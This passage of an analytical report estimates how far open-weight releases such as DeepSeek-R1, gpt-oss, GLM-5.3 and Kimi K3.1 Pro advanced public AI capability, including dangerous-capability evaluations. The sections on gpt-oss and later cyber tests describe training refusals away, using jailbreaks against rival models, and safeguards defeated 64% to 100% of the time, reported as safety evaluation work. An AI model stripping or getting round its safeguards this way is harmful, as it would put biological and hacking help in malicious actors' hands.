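The four stages made the model far more pleasant to use but barely improved its mathematics. A rival that had worked out the reinforcement learning would therefore already have had most of R1's mathematical ability. The rest of the training was closer to the post-training that every large developer already did.

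### How good it was

DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024 and which was better than o1-preview. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.0% |
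| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% | 28.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% | 50.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 45.3% |

R1 doubled V3's score in mathematics but improved much less on practical software work. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes a long time. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators.

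The comparison with o1 is not perfectly fair, since DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. DeepSeek also concedes that its training data may contain reworded versions of older test questions. Those questions can't explain most of the result in mathematics, because R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, compared with 80% for o1.

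### What the $294,000 paid for

In September 2025, DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the base model's cost. Both sets of figures are based on a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

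| | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, including its base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $294,000 that many news reports quoted covers only the last three items, which are 5% of the total. The total also leaves out salaries and the earlier research. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve on the AIME. It then ran promising experiments on a model with about 30 billion. It also tried and abandoned two other methods: grading each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through possible solutions the way the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves. A rival starting from nothing would have had to pay for similar failures.

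The figures for the final runs are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than V3. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

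The split between the two costs matters for R1's counterfactual advance because V3-Base, the expensive part, had already been public for almost four weeks when R1 came out. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars and access to about 500 suitable chips could have paid for the remaining training. Most of them lacked the knowledge that such a simple method would work and the engineering skill to run it on a model that large. If DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself, another laboratory could have turned V3-Base into a reasoning model once it had worked out the method.

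### The rivals

At least two other Chinese companies were already working on reasoning models. The scores below are the developers' own, except those of QwQ-32B-Preview, which DeepSeek reported.

| Model | Developer | Date | Weights published | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | Yes | 50% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Yes | 80% | 72% |
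| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | No | 78% | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 6 March 2025 | Yes | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | Yes | 86% | 71% |

QwQ-32B-Preview came out 53 days before R1, so it can't have used R1's weights or paper. Alibaba therefore already had a reasoning project and was willing to publish the results. QwQ-32B-Preview was the best publicly available reasoning model for mathematics until R1, which scored 30 percentage points higher on the AIME.

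Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 is the best evidence that others could have found R1's method. Its paper describes much the same approach: reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, without tree search or a model that grades each step. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, so neither company can have copied the other's paper. Even without R1, other laboratories would have learned from Moonshot that month that the simple method worked. But Moonshot did not release the weights, so Kimi k1.5 did not directly help people who wanted to run such a model themselves.

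**QwQ-32B** matched R1 on the AIME 45 days after R1's release, with a twentieth as many parameters. Alibaba built it on a base model from September 2024 and presented it as the successor to its November preview, so the project predates R1. But the announcement mentioned R1 as an example of what reinforcement learning could achieve, and the training was similar. Alibaba fine-tuned the model on initial examples, used reinforcement learning to reward correct mathematics and working code, and then added a shorter round for general skills.

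The source of the initial examples is unclear and could matter a lot. DeepSeek ran its own reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which then scored 47% on the AIME. When it instead fine-tuned the base model on R1's solutions, the model scored 72.6%. Alibaba's 80% might therefore reflect help from R1's outputs, but it might equally reflect better reinforcement learning or help from a larger reasoning model that Alibaba had previewed in February.

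**Qwen3-235B-A22B** was the first of these models to match R1 in science as well as mathematics, 99 days after R1's release. Alibaba almost certainly planned the base model before it saw R1, because DeepSeek took nearly two months to pre-train V3 and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than twice as much text. The reasoning training is less clearly independent of R1. Alibaba used GRPO, which had been public since 2024, but it also used QwQ-32B to write the worked solutions for the first stage. If QwQ-32B had learned from R1, then Qwen3 had indirectly learned from it too.

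Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, released in early April, also beat R1 on GPQA, but Nvidia had trained it partly on R1's answers, so it doesn't count as an independent rival.

### Six weeks or six months?

Assuming that Alibaba would have published the same models on the same dates without R1 gives a low estimate of R1's effect. On that assumption, R1 advanced public access by 45 days in competition mathematics. In graduate-level science, QwQ-32B matched part of R1's improvement after 45 days, and Qwen3 matched almost all the rest after 99 days. V3 had already made a score of 59% publicly available, so the advance counts only the higher scores that R1 added, and it averaged about 70 days across them.

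A high estimate comes from assuming that Alibaba depended so heavily on R1 that it would not have caught up by the summer without it. The next clear candidate is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published on 5 August 2025. It was well ahead of R1 on both tests, and OpenAI didn't need DeepSeek's method because it had invented reasoning models. On this assumption, R1 advanced public access by 197 days, or six and a half months.

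| Assumption | Competition mathematics | R1's top level in science |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's dates would have been the same | 45 days | 99 days |
| R1 saved Alibaba one month | 75 days | 129 days |
| Alibaba would not have caught up before August 2025 | 197 days | 197 days |

An advance of two to four months seems most plausible, with the shorter end applying to mathematics. The high estimate seems unlikely because Alibaba had published a reasoning model before R1, Moonshot had found the same method independently, and even a laboratory that started only in January could have tried that method on V3-Base. The low estimate assumes that R1 was of no use to Alibaba, even though Alibaba cited it and could download it for six weeks before releasing QwQ-32B.

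The six and a half months are only a rough upper limit, because R1 probably influenced OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source and needed a different strategy. Without R1, OpenAI might have published gpt-oss later or not at all.

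These estimates also assume that DeepSeek's earlier releases were available. If DeepSeek had withheld V3 as well, a rival would have needed its own base model, and R1's publication would have made the highest levels accessible earlier by a wider margin. The effect on mathematics would probably have been smaller, since QwQ-32B didn't use V3-Base.

### What the reproductions reproduced

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but did not publish the full training data or code. Several groups immediately tried to recreate the missing data and code.

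Within a week of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They used R1-Zero's training method to teach a model with 3 billion parameters a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to test possible answers and correct itself, and the run cost less than $30. This showed that the basic effect was real and easy to reproduce, but the model had learned only a number game and was far less capable than R1 in general.

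Hugging Face's more ambitious Open-R1 project planned to rebuild the fine-tuning data first, then the reinforcement learning, and finally the whole sequence. In February it released 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, and in May it released a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched the one DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. The project had reproduced that fine-tuning step, which required R1's weights or outputs, but it had not produced an independent R1.

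The most informative attempt came in March from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, who tried to match DeepSeek's 47% on the AIME using the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Plain GRPO reached only 30%, and they suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. They made several changes to the method, called the result DAPO, and reached 50% in half as many training steps. They also published their code and data. This matched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the smaller model about eight weeks after R1's release, but their model still scored 30 points below R1.

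Zichen Liu and colleagues also questioned how much of R1-Zero's reasoning behavior came from reinforcement learning. In a March paper on this kind of training, they found that base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, sometimes reflected on their answers before any reinforcement learning. This is compatible with DeepSeek's account that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, including many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers deliberately.

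The reproductions are also relevant to the suspicion that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed such examples. DeepSeek also tried its method on a small Alibaba model from August 2024, before anyone could have collected o1's answers. The trained model solved 22% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own chat version.

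That result supports the lower estimates of R1's advance. If reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without a stronger model to copy, Alibaba and others could have trained strong reasoning models without R1's outputs, though perhaps more slowly. R1 did influence what researchers worked on. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". Without R1, some of that work would have been inspired by Kimi k1.5 or o1.

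### Who else decided to publish

R1 may have done more for public access by changing other companies' plans than by being available a few months early. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek in releasing their models openly. Baidu is the clearest case. On 14 February 2025, 25 days after R1's release, it announced that it would open its next generation of models, and it published the ERNIE 4.5 weights on 30 June. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much open release could help a model spread.

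Baidu's change of policy did little to advance what anyone could obtain in the following year. Baidu made none of the models that set records on Epoch AI's index between May 2025 and September 2026. ERNIE 4.5 gave people another model to choose from, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published better ones.

Moonshot's change had much larger consequences. It kept Kimi k1.5 closed in January 2025, published the weights of Kimi K2 that July, and went on to set several of the later records. If R1's release led Moonshot to publish its weights, then DeepSeek's decision contributed to those records. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Moonshot was also competing for users and developers in a market where Alibaba had been publishing strong models since 2024.

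This kind of influence is hard to express as a number of months. Suppose R1 caused a company to start publishing models, and its next four each came out two months before any equally capable open model. R1 would then have contributed up to two months at each of four capability levels, all above R1's own. But if the company would have started publishing six months later anyway, only the models it released in those six months count toward R1's contribution. Nobody has good evidence about how long Baidu or Moonshot would have waited.

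### Was it useful for real work?

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider R1 much less important. They write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work" and contrast it with the open models of mid-2026, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Taken literally, this is an exaggeration. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other model of its kind. Downloads don't measure useful work, but Sun's group also tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data, and found it among the best models at balancing ability and cost.

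Their view has more support when applied to software, including from DeepSeek's own results. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 raised the best DeepSeek score from 42% to 49%, still slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on sale since October 2024. On Aider-Polyglot, it gained less than four points over V3. It also couldn't use tools, which coding agents depend on. R1 added little to what the public already had for that kind of work, so it matters less how many months early the improvement arrived.

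On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, open models did not catch up with o1-preview until the updated R1-0528 in May 2025. DeepSeek's comparison is partly consistent with this. R1 equalled o1 in mathematics but was 17 points behind on obscure facts and eight behind on editing code, so R1 can appear level with o1 or clearly behind it, depending on the mix of tests.

Choosing the later model changes which capabilities can be credited to R1. Someone who needed to solve competition mathematics on their own machines got a suitable model in January, probably two to three months sooner than they would have without R1. But anyone who needed everything o1-preview could do on SemiAnalysis's tests had to wait until May, and the January release helped them only if it helped DeepSeek or another developer reach that level sooner.

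## Tests of single releases for dangerous capabilities

A capability index averages many skills, so it can hide a change in one of them. Each field has its own public capability floor, set by the open-weight model that is best at that field's tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not raise the general floor in August 2025, but it could still have raised the floor in biology or hacking. OpenAI tried to determine whether it would before publishing the weights.

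### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Developers of open-weight models had mostly estimated the danger by counting how often a model refused harmful requests. That is a poor guide when users can train the refusals away, so OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and could train this model further but not build an equal one from scratch.

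OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make a version that almost never refused. It trained a second version on biology tasks with a web browser, and a third on security puzzles like those in hacking competitions. It published none of them. It then compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

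| Biology test | Further-trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in print) | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench (explaining why an experiment failed) | Worse | Clearly better |

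The last result is the strongest evidence that gpt-oss added to what was already available. Scientists with doctorates based the TroubleshootingBench questions on procedures from their own laboratories that are not online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on this test.

OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the further-trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison, but Qwen3 Thinking was already ahead of R1-0528 on the general index. If it was also a few points better at biology, gpt-oss had no lead on these tests by the time its weights came out.

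OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not substantially advance it.

### The rivals got no extra training

OpenAI admits that the comparison was unequal because it gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other open-weight models as their developers had released them. This underestimates what an attacker could get from the other models. For example, if gpt-oss scored four points higher than R1-0528, but the same training would have added three points to R1-0528, the real lead would be one point. If the training would have added six points, R1-0528 would lead by two.

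This flaw tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more reliable in one respect. The study's fairest comparison is between unmodified gpt-oss without browsing and the other models as released. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those other models was already at or near gpt-oss's level.

The exaggeration may not be large. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from ending its refusals and from browsing, but OpenAI had already used jailbreaks to get past the other models' refusals on the test where refusals mattered most, and it gave R1-0528 a browser in the SecureBio comparison. The tests also err in the other direction. OpenAI had fairly little training data and gave the model only basic tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

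Because of this unequal treatment, the study doesn't establish how dangerous skilled users could make the baseline models (R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which anyone could already download. OpenAI cautions that developers should also consider the absolute danger of a release, because many small increases can add up.

### A missing comparison in cybersecurity

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, and no version of gpt-oss did better. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Training on the security puzzles brought no clear improvement. OpenAI noticed that the model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with security.

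These results put gpt-oss behind the closed frontier, but they don't establish whether it was ahead of other open-weight models. Figures that NIST published later partly fill the gap:

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws in web applications) | 42% | 36% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 50% | 36% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71% | 81% |

gpt-oss scored ten points lower than R1-0528 on science questions but six and 14 points higher on the two hacking tests. It may well have raised the level of hacking capability that anyone can obtain without raising the level of general capability. We would need the scores of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, both released in July 2025, to be sure. OpenAI's study emphasised biology, where the danger seemed closer, and its finding of little added risk in cybersecurity rested mainly on how weak all the models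 were.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

By 2026 nobody could rely on that weakness. In July of that year, the British government's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst could manage to those that usually take a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

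AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for this.

The American government's CAISI published its own tests of GLM-5.2 the same month in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which combines several hacking tests into one score and several tests of overall ability into another. In October, Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

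| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
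| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | 6–7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models it tested. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The ranges overlap and are based on few models, so they are modest evidence that the lag shrank.

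Much of the disagreement comes from task length. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. CAISI's tests consist of separate problems, and its four-month figure matches AISI's result on short tasks. AISI gives its network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

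The higher October estimate also covers a different model and follows a jump in the abilities of the best closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. An open model released in late August that fell just short of them would match only the closed models of February or March, so its lag would be about six months even if it had nearly caught up. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict how quickly open models would match the April jump.

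It isn't clear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI measured a general lag of four months in May, shorter than the cyber lag it published in October. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Cost also affects what a release adds. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was weaker at hacking, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times. It may have added more than its scores reflect for simple attacks where many failures are acceptable.

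### A better score without the most dangerous skill

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In one of ten attempts, it took over the whole network, as four closed models had done before it.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

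So Kimi K3 raised the average score for hacking and helped people who needed only the early stages of an attack, but it didn't make the worst attacks on this test, which take full control of the browser's engine, any more available. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness, which would make sense if the closed models Moonshot learned from seldom demonstrated such attacks.

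The target makes a big difference too. On Moonshot's own test, which also requires the model to run code of its choice, Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks. Those tasks involve other software, include a short hint and allow three attempts.

Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company rewarded the model during training for finding security flaws, to make it a better programmer. The model also became very good at exploiting flaws. Z.AI then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

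In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compare the model with Mythos Preview, which, like GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks unaided. In their simulations, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, and that defenders can benefit too.

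Anthropic sells a competing model, though CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The comparison with Claude's safeguards is a bigger problem, because an attacker in August could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and neither had refused to build exploits in the government tests. GLM-5.3 therefore added only its extra skill compared with Kimi K3.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

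*Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model became steadily better at hacking as the company increased its post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

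Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills and compared the two. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives a score for a rival open model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
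| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model gained 48 percentage points over Kimi K3 and would have gained 57 without the cuts, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

On this test, the removal determined whether the release raised the public floor. The uncut model would have scored about five points above V4.1 Flash, but the released one scored about five points below it. K3.1 Pro was well ahead of V4.1 Flash in general ability, according to the index scores that Franzen reports. By these two measures, Moonshot raised the public floor for general ability but not for exploiting software flaws. The floor for exploiting flaws stayed the same only because DeepSeek had already published a model that was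 better at it, which an attacker could use instead.

AISI then found that K3.1 Pro had raised the level of capability available to anyone in another kind of hacking. In December the institute tested the model on new simulated networks with better defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Anthropic's June model. That is a lag of about five months, roughly unchanged since July. Neither model could take over the hardest network.

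Some of these results rest on few attempts. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed one of the networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from about 3% to 56%, so the models could be equally good at this task or one could be much better.

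A likely reason the removal did so little here is that attacking a network takes planning, careful use of tools and recovery from mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, with gains in all of them. That training would improve these general skills even if it included no security tasks. This explanation fits what OpenAI saw in 2025, when gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it lacked the same skills.

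Removing biology data worked even less well for OpenAI. Before training gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same halving. After OpenAI trained both not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. Halving the data may have removed too little, or the models may have learned the same things from other sources.

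So a developer can hold back part of a dangerous skill while raising the general capability available to anyone, but the evidence from hacking suggests that it can't hold back most of that skill. Even the part it holds back may be recoverable, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on security tasks again. The uncut version's scores suggest that this could regain at least nine or ten points. Moonshot's figures come from its own test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they don't have the uncut model.

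Moonshot defends the release partly on the grounds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's figure of a five-month lag supports this, but a model can trail closed models and still be far ahead of every other open one.

### From a step to a number of months

A test on release day measures only how far a model leads the open models already available. Expressing that lead in months requires giving later open models the same test to see when one catches up. For the biology results on gpt-oss, that would mean first testing Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because gpt-oss may not have improved on them at all, and then each strong open release after August 2025.

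The government tests of 2026 allow a rough calculation for hacking if we assume that Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights as planned, two weeks after the announcement on 14 August, and that K3.1 Pro overtook GLM-5.3.

| Best open-weight model for hacking | Weights available | Next to lead | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Kimi K3 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 68 |

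These waits are close to the typical two months on the general index. Z.AI's delay accounts for 14 of Kimi K3's 32 days, so even a short pause can matter much when leads are brief. The 68-day wait is the least certain, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash may have passed GLM-5.3 earlier. As with the general index, these waits could be too long if untested rivals caught up sooner, or too short if rival developers learned from earlier releases.

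Even an exact number of months would not establish how much harm a release could cause. The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers built in. AISI's newer networks have antivirus software and patched machines, but they are still simulations. OpenAI's biology tests consist mostly of harmless questions about laboratory work, and a good score doesn't show that a beginner with the model could do the work. Trials with novices measure that more directly.

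Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 under more realistic conditions. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it against six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published fixes for certain flaws but had not yet delivered them to users, and the model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unpatched browser. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The damage such an attack could do depends on how long users wait for the update, and Mozilla can shorten that wait regardless of which models are public.

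## What others build on a released model

Anyone can improve a released model, and its developer can't take it back. R1 was an improvement on V3-Base, which was already public. A test on release day therefore measures only part of what a release makes available. Whether later improvements lengthen the counterfactual advance depends on whether people could have made them to another model instead.

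### Ways to improve a finished model

People improve released models in several ways:

- They fine-tune the model or train it further with reinforcement learning. To save computing power, many train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones.
- They distil it into a smaller model.
- They merge two or more models that share a base, for example by averaging their weights.
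- They compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at four. This usually costs some accuracy, but the model then runs on cheaper machines.
- They leave the weights alone and write better prompts, or a program that lets the model search the web, run code or choose the best of several attempts.

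Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have reached the new performance without the improvement.
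4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore more than 20.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Running cost |
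|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

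If training costs fall sixfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 20 months. But each gain applies only to the tests used to measure it. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a more than 3,900-fold gain on that task and none on many other language tasks.

These figures are now mainly historical. Today's reasoning models already work step by step, so developers can't add that gain again. Newer estimates of the gain from distillation are lower, at least across a broad range of tasks, where Ho guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold. Costs have also risen. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, while DeepSeek spent about 5% of V3's cost to turn it into R1-Zero and R1.

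### R1's smaller copies

DeepSeek published several smaller models along with R1, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares four of them with R1:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH (competition problems, mostly easier) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
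| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model needs only about a twentieth of the memory that R1 does, although it looks almost as large in this table. A computer running R1 has to store all 671 billion parameters.

How much of R1's performance a distilled model keeps depends on the test. The smallest distilled model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it lost most of R1's lead over random guessing, which scores 25%. OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse than the full models at recalling facts, though in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

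For people limited to models of about 32 billion parameters, R1's distilled version raised the best public AIME score from 50%, set by QwQ-32B-Preview, to 72.6%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, overtook it 45 days later. Distillation extended R1's advance in mathematics to people who couldn't run R1, but the distilled model's lead at this size lasted no longer than R1's own.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

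Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with substantially more compute. Its weights came out 100 days after K3's.

Most of the 11-point gain on the Intelligence Index came from long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench. Franzen also reports a 312-point gain on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks scored with Elo ratings. A model with a 312-point lead wins about 86% of direct comparisons.

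The gain can vary a lot even between two tests of programming. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by about five points on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, from 55.95% to 61.2%, but by 54 points on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench limits the resources a model can use and applies strict pass-or-fail checks, so K3 may have failed many Terminal-Bench tasks because of bad working habits that more training could fix, rather than because it couldn't program well enough.

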